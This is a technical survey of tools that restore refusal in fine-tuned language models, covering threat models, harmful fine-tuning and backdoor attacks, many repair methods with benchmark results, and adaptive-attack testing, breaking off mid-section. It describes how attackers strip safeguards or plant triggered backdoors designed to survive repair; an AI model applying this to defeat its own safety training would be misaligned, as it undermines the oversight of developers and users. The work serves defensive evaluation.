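# Adaptive Attacks on Published Tools for Repairing Language Model Safety

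## What safety repair is and which attackers it faces

Safety repair is a change to a language model, made after someone has fine-tuned it, that restores the model's refusal of harmful requests. Models learn to refuse late in their training, and further training can remove this behaviour. A developer first trains a model to predict the next word across a vast body of text, some of it harmful. The resulting model writes fluently but has no settled tendency to refuse requests, so the developer then gives it alignment training. *GradShield* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence, in which supervised training on example answers teaches the model to follow instructions, and reinforcement learning from human feedback then rewards the behaviour people want and discourages unsafe answers. After this training, the model will refuse to explain, for example, how to rob a bank.

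Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit the model to a job such as summarising dialogues or answering medical questions. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. Training a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter takes fewer computing resources. This method keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. An adapter is therefore a small file that people can share separately from the model it modifies.

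### Why harmless training weakens refusal

Safety drift is the unintended loss of refusal through fine-tuning. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned eight chat models on ordinary, harmless data to make 138 versions. In 84 of them, compliance with harmful requests rose by at least ten percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning. It complied with 34% to 59% after LoRA training on general instruction-following examples, and with up to 84% after full fine-tuning. The same amount of LoRA training on school maths problems or medical exam questions left compliance below 2%.

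Whether refusal weakens depends on more than the kind of data. In one other model, the maths problems did weaken it. Runs with the same model and data also differed by up to 26 points depending on the random seed.

Fine-tuning weakens safety partly because the training objective rewards doing the task and nothing in it rewards staying safe, according to *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026). This doesn't explain why refusal is lost so early while other abilities survive. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several possible explanations from earlier work, including that alignment shapes only the first few words of an answer, that it is encoded in a sparse set of weights, and that some harmless data resemble the alignment data too closely. Another popular explanation is that the damage comes from a few unusual examples whose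 training signal conflicts with safety. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Safety Routing Breaks* by fine-tuning on low-conflict samples and on random samples, and both did about as much damage.

Guo and colleagues argue instead that alignment mostly teaches a model to connect its existing internal representation of harmful content to a refusal, and that fine-tuning disturbs this connection. Cao and colleagues' measurements fit this well. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to separate harmful from harmless requests using the aligned model's internal states, then applied the same probes unchanged to every fine-tuned version. At the last word of the request, the probes still separated the two almost perfectly in all 138 models. At the last position before the answer starts, harmful requests had drifted toward the harmless side. In models whose refusal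 had weakened, the original threshold missed a median of 39% of harmful requests at that position.

A probe can show that a model contains information without showing that the model uses it, and Cao and colleagues make no causal claim. Their probes also performed worse on requests from unfamiliar sources. Guo and colleagues provide more direct causal evidence. They swapped internal states between an aligned model and its fine-tuned copy, and found that the final layer had the most influence on whether the model refused or complied.

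If this picture is right, a repair has little to rebuild. A few safety examples were enough to restore refusal in Guo and colleagues' experiments, and starting the answer with a stock refusal phrase could halve the rate of unsafe answers without changing the weights. But the repair may not last, because a connection that can be restored with a little training can plausibly be broken just as easily.

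### Where repair sits in a model's life

A provider can protect a model's refusals before, during or after fine-tuning. Before fine-tuning, it can harden the aligned model, for instance by simulating harmful updates and making the model less sensitive to them. During fine-tuning, it can filter the customer's data, mix in examples of refusal, or limit how far the weights move. After fine-tuning, it can repair the model. *SLDR* (2026) groups repair methods into those that recover selected weights, those that prune or perturb weights, those that realign the model by training it further on examples of safe behaviour, and those that intervene as the model answers.

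One reason to repair a model after its safety has been damaged, according to *Antibody* (2026), is that other defences may work only under particular training settings, while a repair gives the provider more control over the model it finally releases. A simpler reason is that someone who downloads a model that a stranger has already fine-tuned cannot act any earlier.

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, note that providers do not usually consider repeating alignment after each fine-tuning job, because it costs too much and may spoil the customisation the customer wanted. A cheap, narrow repair could in principle avoid both problems. Akram, Yenugu and colleagues (2026), in *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?*, point out that, whatever the repair costs, the provider may not know which examples did the harm, how they altered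 the model, or whether someone will fine-tune it again.

### Three attackers and the order of moves

That last difficulty depends heavily on who is attacking. A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Three threat models matter here, and they differ most in who acts last.

**The uploader** is a customer of a fine-tuning service. In Huang and colleagues' threat model, the customer chooses the training data and controls nothing else. The provider picks the training method and its settings, may filter the data, and runs the finished model on its own servers. A fraction *p* of the data is harmful, and *p* = 0 describes an honest customer whose model may still become less safe. The survey suggests that a dishonest customer may want to draw harmful answers from the provider's service to get the provider into legal trouble. A policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred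 AI (HAI) describes an early experiment in which fine-tuning on ten explicitly harmful examples overrode many of a model's guardrails, at a cost of $0.20 on OpenAI's service.

Here the provider acts last, so it can train, repair and test a model and then decline to release it. Microsoft, for example, automatically evaluates a fine-tuned model and blocks deployment if the model produces too much harmful content. The uploader sees only the model's answers, never its weights, but can also learn from a rejection. Microsoft lists the categories of harm in which the model failed, invites the customer to revise the data and resubmit, and doesn't charge for the failed run. Checks also miss some attacks. The automated auditor in *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025) caught 56.2% of adversarial fine-tunes at a false-positive rate of 1%.

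Much of the literature assumes this setting, but its best-known example, OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning, is closing. OpenAI stopped accepting new customers in May 2026 and will accept no new jobs from anyone after 6 January 2027. Other companies still sell fine-tuning on different terms. Together AI's *Together Post-Training*, for example, offers customers tuned versions of open models that they then own. A customer who can take the weights away is no longer limited to what an uploader can do.

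**The publisher** releases a fine-tuned model or an adapter for others to use. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies the case in which a company takes an untrusted model from an open platform and realigns it before using it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the open sharing of LoRA adapters as common and points out that an attacker who distributes one needs no control over anyone else's training.

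The defender again acts last, perhaps in private, and the publisher may never see the repaired model. Before release, though, the publisher has far more power than the uploader. The publisher can set every weight, run a published repair on their own copy, see what survives, and try again before anyone else downloads the model. An uploader can also rehearse, but only on a stand-in for the provider's model. The publisher wants persistence, meaning that the planted behaviour survives the repair. That behaviour may be a general willingness to answer harmful requests, or a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger.

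**The weight holder** has the repaired model itself and can train it again. This attacker can see the repaired weights, the effect of each attempt and often the aligned original for comparison. The attacker also acts last, so the defender cannot respond. The repair's durability is therefore all that matters, meaning how far the restored safety survives further attacks on the weights and how much data, training and computing power it takes to wear it down. Zhang and colleagues alternated attack and realignment over several rounds and found that both became harder as the rounds went on, while the model became less useful. This is only slightly reassuring for the defender, since a real weight holder needs to succeed only once.

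The uploader and the publisher attack before the repair runs, so the defender can examine the damaged model before responding. This should favour the defender, but the repair method was published before the attack. An attacker who has read the paper knows roughly what the repair will do to the model and can prepare the model accordingly. The defender still has some private choices, such as which published repair to use, with which safety examples and at what strength. The central uncertainty about public repair is how much protection those choices provide.

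Threat models in this literature do not always specify whether the attacker has read the defence. Li and colleagues list awareness of defences among the things that vary between studies. Huang and colleagues require the defender's harmful examples to differ from the attacker's, because otherwise the test is meaningless, but they set no comparable rule about the attacker's knowledge of the defence.

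A fixed attack is chosen without regard to the defence under test, whereas an adaptive attacker knows the defence and chooses the attack in response. Most published evidence on repair concerns harmless drift or fixed attacks. Evidence that a repair reverses drift is useful to honest customers, but it provides very little information about how the repair would fare against an attacker who planned for it.

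### What counts as a successful attack

The most common measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that the attacked model answers. Guo and colleagues write it, for a model with weights θ and a set H of harmful requests, as

ASR(θ) = (1 / |H|) × Σ 1[judge labels the model's answer to x unsafe],

where the sum runs over every request x in H and each term is 1 if the judge finds the answer unsafe and 0 otherwise. The judge is usually another language model.

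Harmfulness scores measure much the same property in other ways. According to Huang and colleagues, some papers report the share of answers that a moderation model flags, others have GPT-4 grade answers on a five-point scale, and others search the text for set phrases. These scores are not interchangeable. One of Cao and colleagues' fine-tuned models answered a request about growing antibiotic-resistant bacteria with a warning instead of its stock apology. Their judge rightly counted that as a refusal, but a search for stock phrases could easily have missed it. The starting point also matters. Ministral-8B, one of their aligned models, already complied with 24.3% of harmful requests before any fine-tuning, so a rate of 30% would mean something quite different for it than for Llama.

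When to measure the rate depends on the order in which the attacker and defender act. The relevant rate is the one after the repair if the attacker is the uploader or the publisher, and the one after another round of training on the repaired model if the attacker is the weight holder.

A successful attack must achieve a high attack success rate and preserve the model's utility, meaning its performance on ordinary, harmless tasks. Researchers measure utility as accuracy on the customer's own task or on general benchmarks. Akram and colleagues include utility in their definition of success for the uploader, because a provider who checks only task performance will not notice the loss of safety if that performance is intact. A publisher needs utility because few people will adopt a model that works badly. The weight holder needs it most directly, because a model too damaged to reason cannot give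 competent help with a harmful project. Repairs must also preserve utility, since a model that refuses every request is useless even though its attack success rate is zero.

Attackers seem to meet the utility condition easily. Across the four models that Zhang and colleagues attacked, average utility was 74.7 out of 100 before the attack and between 68.5 and 75.7 afterwards, depending on the training method. Even harmless fine-tuning can reduce safety much more than utility. Guo and colleagues saw attack success rates of up to 85.7% after fine-tuning on only 100 harmless examples, while accuracy on a set of science questions fell by about 10%.

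A backdoored model can refuse every ordinary harmful request and pass its utility tests, yet comply when the trigger appears. Its attack success rate must therefore be measured both with and without the trigger, but a defender who does not know the trigger can measure only the rate without it. Hu and colleagues explicitly exclude backdoors from their study because they assume a safety test that reflects the model's true state.

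## How the published repair methods work

Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) count more than thirty methods for preventing or repairing safety drift in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*. They complain that researchers typically test a method on their own damaged model, with their own judge and against their own baselines, which makes results from different papers hard to compare. The methods are easier to compare by what they need from the defender and what they assume about the damage. The assumptions matter most here, because an attacker who has read a method will look for a way to make its assumptions false.

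Many methods need a reference model, which is a trusted aligned or base model to compare with the fine-tuned one. Below, θ_a denotes the aligned model's weights before fine-tuning, θ_f its weights afterwards, and Δ = θ_f − θ_a the change.

### Adding a safety vector

RESTA (Restoring Safety through Task Arithmetic), from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, repairs a model by addition alone. The defender first computes a safety vector, the difference in weights between an aligned model and its unaligned counterpart θ_u:

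s = θ_a − θ_u

The obvious choice for θ_u is the model as it stood before alignment training. But alignment training also makes a model more helpful, so that difference would mix safety with helpfulness. Bhardwaj and colleagues instead make their own unaligned model by fine-tuning the aligned one on a small set of harmful questions with compliant answers. This strips out refusal and leaves most other abilities alone, so the difference should consist mainly of safety. The repaired model is

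θ_r = θ_f + γs

where γ sets the strength of the repair. To see why this might work, suppose that fine-tuning made a useful change t and also pushed the model backwards along the safety vector by some amount λ. Then θ_f = θ_a + t − λs, and the repair gives

θ_r = θ_a + t − (λ − γ)s

If γ equals λ, the damage cancels exactly. With γ at 0.5, three-eighths of the damage remains if λ is 0.8, and the repair overshoots if λ is 0.2. Nobody knows λ for a particular model. Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 throughout because it worked stably across their tasks.

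The tests of RESTA measured safety drift in Llama-2-7B-Chat after fine-tuning on harmless data, which covered instructions in Chinese, English and Hindi, programming, and maths. RESTA cut the average share of harmful answers across these tasks and three existing benchmarks from 18.6% to 5.1% after LoRA training and from 9.2% to 1.5% after full fine-tuning. More damage remained on a new set of 550 questions in eleven categories of harm, where the share fell from 33.6% to 12.2% after LoRA training. Some runs also used DARE, which resets a random 30% of the fine-tuning changes to zero and scales up the rest, leaving fewer changes for the safety vector to counteract.

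A newer method called SPECTRA transfers something narrower. Chhabra, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, average the aligned model's internal states over harmful requests and subtract the average over harmless ones. The result is a refusal direction r. They then change a weight matrix W of the fine-tuned model to

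W′ = W + α r rᵀ Π W

where α sets the strength and Π keeps only the output directions that are most active on harmful requests. If a layer's output was h, it becomes h + βr, with β = α rᵀΠh. The push towards refusal should therefore be strong on harmful requests and close to zero on ordinary ones, without any separate classifier.

In a preliminary test on a medical version of Llama-2, run without the restriction Π, this direction cut the success rate of GCG, an automated search for adversarial prompts, from 31% to 4%. The fine-tuned model's own refusal direction cut it only to 25%. GCG adapts its prompts to the model it attacks but does not change the weights, so the test does not cover an attacker who prepares the weights before the repair.

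### Projecting and merging layers

Safe LoRA, which Hsu and colleagues introduced in 2024, filters the fine-tuning changes instead of adding to them. For each layer it takes the difference V between the weights of an aligned model and those of its base model, and builds the matrix

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

which approximates a projection onto the directions in which alignment moved that layer. The method compares the layer's fine-tuning update ΔW with its projection CΔW. If the two point in sufficiently different directions, it replaces the update with the projection, and otherwise it leaves the layer alone. The assumption is that changes outside the alignment directions cause the damage. A projection can't tell forwards from backwards, however: it preserves a movement against the alignment direction as readily as a movement along it.

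SafeMERGE (Djuhera and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of comparison to find layers that have strayed, but then blends them. The defender trains a second model on safety examples and replaces each stray update with a weighted average,

αΔW_task + (1 − α)ΔW_safe

This keeps some of the task-specific change even in a suspect layer. It also needs one more trusted model than Safe LoRA does.

Three other research groups have tested Safe LoRA, with very different results. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) applied it to a model fine-tuned on harmless maths problems. The share of safe answers rose from 80.1% to 99.9%, but maths accuracy fell from 43.1% to 22.6%. RESTA, with the same safety vector, reached 99.3% and kept accuracy at 41.9%. *Panacea* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found almost no effect across three chat models fine-tuned on partly harmful data,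 with the average harmful score going from 43.5% to 44.5%. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) found an intermediate effect, with the harmful score falling from 37.3% to 30.5%.

The experiments differ in data, benchmarks and judges. Even so, Safe LoRA's effect must depend heavily on how its threshold is set, since it halved maths ability in one laboratory and did nothing in another. All three groups were also comparing Safe LoRA with their own methods, so they had little reason to tune it well.

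### Removing or replacing parameters

Antidote assumes that some weights produce harmful answers and that a defender can find and delete them. Huang, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *Antidote*, start with a set D of harmful questions with harmful answers and give each weight w_j the score

score_j = (1 / |D|) × Σ |w_j| · ‖X_j‖

where the sum runs over the examples in D and X_j is the input that reaches the weight. A weight scores highly if it is large and receives strong input while the model processes harmful text. Antidote sets the top-scoring weights to zero, 20% of them by default. It needs no reference model and took about two and a half minutes.

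Antidote's results are modest. Across training sets that were 0% to 50% harmful, the average harmful score fell from 73.5% to 60.9%, while accuracy on the customer's task fell from 95.0% to 93.1%. When the data were entirely harmless, Antidote made no useful difference to the harmful score (52.3% before, 52.9% after). Pruning 25% of the weights lowered the score to 57.0% in the default attack setting, but accuracy fell much further, to 80.1%.

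One of Huang and colleagues' own checks casts doubt on the premise that a distinct set of harmful weights exists. They repeated the procedure but chose the weights with harmless data, and the average harmful score was 68.5%, compared with 67.4% with harmful data. If such a set existed, harmful data should find it much more reliably than harmless data does.

Wu and colleagues' IRR (Identify, Remove and Recalibrate) is more selective because it removes changes to weights and leaves the original weights in place. IRR marks a change Δ_i as unsafe if two conditions hold. First, the change must oppose the safety vector (Δ_i · s_i ≤ 0). Second, the weight must matter for refusal, which IRR estimates from the squared gradient of the log-probability of a refusal, averaged over harmful questions. IRR resets the marked weights to their aligned values. Some of the removed changes will have been useful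 for the task, so IRR then uses second derivatives of the loss to adjust the remaining weights to compensate.

On the maths model, IRR raised the share of safe answers to 99.6% and left accuracy almost unchanged at 42.9%. On a programming model, IRR preserved the full coding score, while RESTA reduced it by about a fifth. After repair, the maths model gave safe answers to 79.7% of jailbreak prompts, up from 35.3% and close to the aligned model's 83%. As with RESTA, the safety damage in these experiments came from fine-tuning on harmless data.

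NLSR (neuron-level safety realignment), from Yi and colleagues (2025), replaces parameters instead of resetting them. The defender first amplifies the aligned model's safety features to make a stronger reference model, then uses it to find the neurons that seem critical for safety. Where fine-tuning has changed those neurons a lot, NLSR replaces them with the reference model's versions. Like IRR, it depends on an importance score that correctly identifies the parts of the model responsible for refusal.

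### Perturbing the weights

Wang and colleagues began with an odd observation. Adding random noise to a fine-tuned model's weights made it less harmful, though it also made it worse at its task. Panacea replaces the noise with a calculated push. If h(w) is the model's loss on harmful examples, a high value means that the model is bad at producing harmful answers. For a small change ε, the loss rises by roughly ε · ∇h(w), so the most effective push of a fixed length ρ points along the gradient:

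ε = ρ ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖

Panacea recalculates this push throughout fine-tuning. It also trains the model to perform the customer's task while remaining easy to push, and adds the final ε when training ends. The defender therefore has to run the fine-tuning, which a provider can do with an uploader's data but someone who downloads a finished model cannot.

When up to 20% of the training data was harmful, Panacea lowered the average harmful score from 40.3% to 19.1% and barely changed maths accuracy. Nearly all the benefit came from the final push. Without it, one model's harmful score was 44.3% instead of 20.1%. Tan and colleagues found that the method became less effective as the share of harmful data rose. It cut the harmful score from 40.4% to 12.9% with 5% harmful data, but only from 51.0% to 41.4% with 20%.

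Tan and colleagues' own method, Q-realign, makes the repair during quantization, a compression step that stores a model's numbers with fewer bits before deployment. It chooses the quantization settings so that the model's internal states on harmless requests stay close to what they were, while its states on harmful requests move further from the harmless side of a boundary learned from the aligned model. The average harmful score fell from 37.3% to 7.6%, and accuracy fell by less than a point. The attacks on Panacea and Q-realign were fixed and used mixtures of harmful and ordinary data.

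### Realignment and unlearning

Realignment is the most familiar repair, and it can take very little data. In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) used one harmful request paired with a refusal. They searched 256 candidates for the pair that would bring the model's behaviour on harmful requests closest to the aligned model's, while keeping its behaviour on ordinary tasks close to the fine-tuned model's. Training on that pair for ten passes took a minute or two.

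Llama-3.1-8B answered 95.5% of harmful requests after an attack with 100 harmful examples, and none after the repair. Mistral-7B's rate fell from 98.5% to 16.4%, below the original model's 23.6%. General refusals worked best for the repair. With a refusal about malware, a Llama-2 model still answered 16.4% of harmful requests, while two of three general refusals left it answering none.

Zhang and colleagues also tested the repair on a backdoor, and it cut Llama's attack success rate with the trigger present from 92.7% to zero. In another test, the attack trained against the same example that the repair would use, and the repair still worked. This second test is closer to an adaptive attack than anything else in the repair papers discussed so far, but it tried only one guess at how to exploit the repair, and the attacker had no chance to improve it.

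One-example patching can reduce a model's utility, despite the claim that it doesn't. *HyperSafe* (Aliev, Hinojosa and colleagues, 2026) applied it to models fine-tuned on twelve other tasks. It restored refusal, but Llama-3-8B's average task accuracy fell from 69.3% to 54.0%, and its accuracy on a set of science questions fell from 86.6% to 18.8%. Qwen2-7B lost about six points on average. Zhang and colleagues had measured almost no loss on database queries, maths and dialogue summaries. The method needs only one example, but a defender still has to check its effect on each task.

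Unlearning works from the opposite end, by training the model away from harmful answers. The defender needs a forget set of harmful requests with compliant answers and a retain set of ordinary examples. The standard method, negative preference optimization (NPO), minimises

−(2/β) × average of log σ(−β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)])

over the forget set. Here π is the probability that the model now gives to answer y for request x, π₀ is the probability it gave before unlearning, σ is the logistic function and β controls how sharply the penalty acts. Simply maximising the loss on harmful answers can wreck a model, because nothing tells the training to stop. With NPO, the pressure fades once the answer has become much less likely than it was. As Seth and colleagues point out, a forget set presumes that the defender can write the harm down.

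### Repair while the model answers

HyperSafe leaves the fine-tuned weights unchanged and attaches a small side network that determines whether the model should answer each request. To fit the side network to each fine-tuned model without training a new one each time, Aliev and colleagues first fine-tune many copies of an aligned model on different tasks and train a side network for each copy. They then train another network, called a hypernetwork, to predict the right side network from a copy's internal states.

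For a new model, the defender runs about 50 prompts from its task, averages the internal states at each layer, and feeds the averages to the hypernetwork, which outputs the side network's weights. The side network then uses the model's internal states to score each request between 0 and 1. Requests that score above the threshold get a refusal, and the fine-tuned model answers the rest.

On tasks the hypernetwork was not trained on, average harmful rates fell from 19–31%, depending on the model and benchmark, to about 0.1% or less. Average accuracy changed by no more than a point, although Llama-3-8B lost about 3.5 points on each of two of its twelve tasks. HyperSafe missed none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set, while Llama Guard 4, a separate 12-billion-parameter safety filter, missed 6.5%.

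These are very good results for safety drift, but they depend on the new model resembling those the hypernetwork was trained on. The harmful rate rose substantially when Aliev and colleagues left instruction-following tasks out of that training. All the training models had drifted by accident. The repair also works only while the side network is running, so anyone who obtains the model's weights has the unsafe model.

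### Repairs aimed at backdoors

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train the model to refuse when it appears. BEEAR (Zeng and colleagues, 2024) relies instead on the observation that quite different triggers shift a model's internal states in a fairly uniform way. It alternates between two steps. The first searches for a single perturbation of the internal states that makes the model misbehave on many requests. The second trains the model to behave safely even under that perturbation, with ordinary examples included to keep it useful. The defender needs examples of both the behaviour they fear and the behaviour they want, so they must have a good guess about what the backdoor does, but they don't need to know what triggers it.

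CROW (Min and colleagues, 2024) requires no such guess. It starts from the observation that internal states usually change smoothly from one layer to the next, while a trigger disrupts this. For a model with L layers and internal states H_l, it measures the disruption as the average of

1 − cos(H_l, H_{l−1})

over consecutive layers. The method perturbs the inputs in whatever way most increases this quantity, then fine-tunes the model on a small set of clean examples to keep the quantity low as well as to answer correctly. It needs no reference model. It does need the backdoor to leave a visible disturbance between layers.

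Both methods sharply reduced the success of the backdoors in their original tests, but they may be less effective against an attacker who trains a backdoor to survive repair.

### Comparing repairs under the same conditions

Seth and colleagues released SafeTune in 2026, a library that applies many of these methods to the same damaged models and scores them the same way. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on up to five kinds of harmless data, giving 16 pairs of model and domain. Each run was a single pass of LoRA training. The refusal rate is an average over seven benchmarks of harmful requests. The table gives each model's original refusal rate and the change after fine-tuning, in percentage points.

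| Model | Original refusal rate | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.3% | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.1% | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 70.1% | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | not run | not run |
| Qwen3-4B | 65.5% | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | not run | not run |

Fifteen of the 16 models refused less than before. General instructions consistently did a lot of harm and maths did little, much as Cao and colleagues found. Code had unpredictable effects, barely affecting Qwen but nearly eliminating refusal in the smaller Llama.

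Seth and colleagues published side-by-side repair results for four of the 16 pairs. The next table shows average refusal rates for three approaches: adding a safety vector, repeating the fine-tuning with a safety constraint, and unlearning with NPO.

| Model and domain | Original | After fine-tuning | Safety vector | Constrained retraining | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 80.3% | 77.5% | 96.7% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
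| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 80.3% | 51.9% | 72.8% | 93.6% | 82.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 80.3% | 51.1% | 71.1% | 95.0% | 98.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 78.1% | 13.6% | 68.0% | 89.0% | 99.1% |

The safety vector takes seconds to apply and worked well where there was little to repair, but in the three harder cases it left the model below its original refusal rate. Constrained retraining did better. However, it starts again from the aligned model and the customer's data, so it prevents the damage rather than repairing it, and it can't be used by someone who has only the finished model.

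Many of the repaired models refuse far more often than the originals did. This may be an improvement, since the original Llama-3.1-8B failed to refuse about a fifth of these requests, but the models may also have become too quick to refuse. SafeTune can measure refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, but the four comparisons don't include that measurement. They are also single runs, so small differences between methods mean little.

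The same model can appear nearly intact or badly broken depending on which safety benchmark a repair paper reports. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5% of harmful requests on HarmBench and 22.1% on AdvBench. Part of the gap probably comes from how the benchmarks detect refusals. HarmBench uses a trained classifier, while AdvBench looks for stock refusal phrases at the start of an answer.

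A medical case study shows how much the strength of a repair matters. Seth and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Its refusal rate on HarmBench fell from 87.0% to 57.5%, while its score on medical exam questions barely changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%. They then added a safety vector at full strength. The refusal rate fell further, to 13.5%, and the exam score fell to 20.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options. At that strength, the vector broke the model as a whole, including its ability to refuse.

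At a fifth of that strength, the same vector raised refusal to 72.0% and left the exam score at 50.0%. SafeMERGE also reached 72.0% refusal, with an exam score of 53.1%, and took under five seconds. RESTA reached only 60.0%, and on AdvBench it lowered refusal from 81.5% to 76.5%. None of the methods fully restored the original refusal rate, and RESTA's result was much weaker than the main results originally reported for it.

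A second case study involved a model fine-tuned on 1,035 loan decisions. Its refusal rate fell by only four points on general benchmarks. On adversarial requests about fair lending, the rate fell from 8.3% to zero, and the share of answers that cited characteristics such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. A weight repair combined with steering, which adjusts internal states as the model answers, returned the refusal rate to 8.3%, but 83% of answers still cited such characteristics.

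SafeTune does not include an attacker. Seth and colleagues produced all the drift themselves with one harmless recipe, and they leave open whether their advice applies to someone else's model with an unknown history, such as one downloaded from a publisher.

### Whether safety has a separate place in the weights

Targeted repairs assume that safety can be located within the model, largely separate from its other behavior. RESTA relies on finding it in a direction, Safe LoRA in a subspace (a limited set of directions), and NLSR in a set of neurons.

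Some evidence supports the published repair methods. Zhang and colleagues examined the gradient from a single refusal example, the direction in which training on that example would move the weights. In Llama-3.1-8B, 20 directions in each weight matrix accounted for 92% of the gradient's energy, the sum of its squared components. The gradient from one general refusal also overlapped heavily with the average gradient over the whole safety set. Correcting the model along about 20 directions restored its original level of safety. Chhabra and colleagues found that an aligned model's refusal direction still works in its fine-tuned descendant, which also supports these methods.

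Ponkshe and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, searched models' weights and internal states for a subspace that governs only safety and found none. Subspaces that strengthened safe behaviour also strengthened unsafe behaviour, and harmful and harmless prompts activated overlapping representations. They concluded that safety is entangled with the parts of the model that matter most for learning in general.

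Zhang and colleagues show that a few directions are enough to change safety, while Ponkshe and colleagues argue that those directions also affect other behaviour. Both can be true, and the results of the repairs suggest that both are. Safe LoRA restored safety but halved a model's maths performance. IRR needs an extra step to undo the harm that its removals do to task performance. Deleting the "harmful" weights that Antidote found had nearly the same effect whether it searched with harmful data or not, which suggests that it found nearly the same weights.

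Repairs also have no reliable location among a model's layers. The change Panacea calculated was largest in the early layers of Llama-2 and in the final layers of Qwen2. In the lending case, SafeTune's diagnosis pointed to the later layers, but strong steering there badly damaged the model's performance, and a gentler change to the early layers worked better.

Refusal most likely depends on a small part of the model that other abilities also use. When repairing ordinary drift, a careful defender can manage this overlap by adjusting the repair's strength and testing both refusal and utility. An attacker, however, does not have to put harmful behaviour in the part of the model that the repair targets.

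### What each method needs and assumes

| Method | What the defender needs besides the fine-tuned model | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| RESTA | An aligned model and an unaligned copy | The damage lies along one known direction |
| SPECTRA | The aligned model; harmful and harmless requests | The aligned model's refusal direction still works after fine-tuning |
| Safe LoRA | Aligned and base models | Changes outside the alignment directions cause the damage |
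| SafeMERGE | Aligned and base models; a model trained on safety examples | The layers that stray furthest cause the damage |
| Antidote | Harmful questions with harmful answers | A limited set of weights produces harmful answers |
| IRR | Aligned and unaligned models; harmful questions with refusals | Damaging changes oppose the safety vector at weights that matter for refusal |
| NLSR | An aligned model, from which to build a stronger reference | Identifiable neurons carry safety |
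| Panacea | Control of the fine-tuning; harmful questions with harmful answers | A small push can disrupt harmful answers and spare the task |
| One-example realignment | One well-chosen refusal | The model still has most of what it needs to refuse |
| Unlearning (NPO) | Harmful answers to forget; ordinary examples to retain | The examples cover the harm |
| Q-realign | An aligned model; harmful and harmless requests | Separating internal states restores refusal |
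| HyperSafe | A hypernetwork trained on other fine-tuned copies of the same model; about 50 task prompts | The new model resembles those copies |
| BEEAR | Examples of feared and wanted behaviour; ordinary examples | One perturbation can stand in for an unknown trigger |
| CROW | A small set of clean examples | A trigger disturbs the passage from layer to layer |

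## How adversarial machine learning tests defences against informed attackers

Repair papers rarely test against an informed attacker. Researchers who study attacks on image classifiers have worked on such tests for about a decade, and developed them largely by breaking defences that others had already tested and published.

### Adversarial examples and the trouble with fixed attacks

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered to make a model go wrong. In the classic case, changes to a photograph that are too small for a person to notice cause a classifier to give it the wrong label. For a classifier f, an image x with true label y and a measure of distance D, the attacker looks for an altered image x′ such that

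D(x, x′) ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y

A common limit ε lets each pixel change by at most 8/255 of its full range. To find x′, the attacker defines a loss L that rises as the classifier gets closer to a mistake, then repeatedly moves the image in the direction that raises L fastest:

x_new = Proj(x_old + α · ∇L / ‖∇L‖)

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves the image back inside the limit if the step goes past it. A typical attack takes hundreds or thousands of steps.

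Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Nobody can compute this exactly for a large network, so researchers run attacks and count the images that survive. As Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021), in *RobustBench*, explain, this gives only an upper bound:

true robust accuracy ≤ share of images that survive every attack tried

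The attack success rate measured on a repaired language model is a minimum, and a better attacker might succeed much more often.

Testing on random inputs doesn't help much, because an attacker searches for rare failures that random tests are likely to miss. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give the example of a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

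A fixed attack searches for inputs that make a model fail, but its designers tuned that search on earlier models. A new defence can stop the attack by disrupting the search, without reducing the number of inputs that fool the model. The defence then scores well, even though an attacker could defeat it by searching differently.

### Gradients that mislead the attacker

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. All nine were claimed to withstand an attacker with full access to the model. Seven relied on what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, meaning that their design gave the attacker's search no useful direction to follow.

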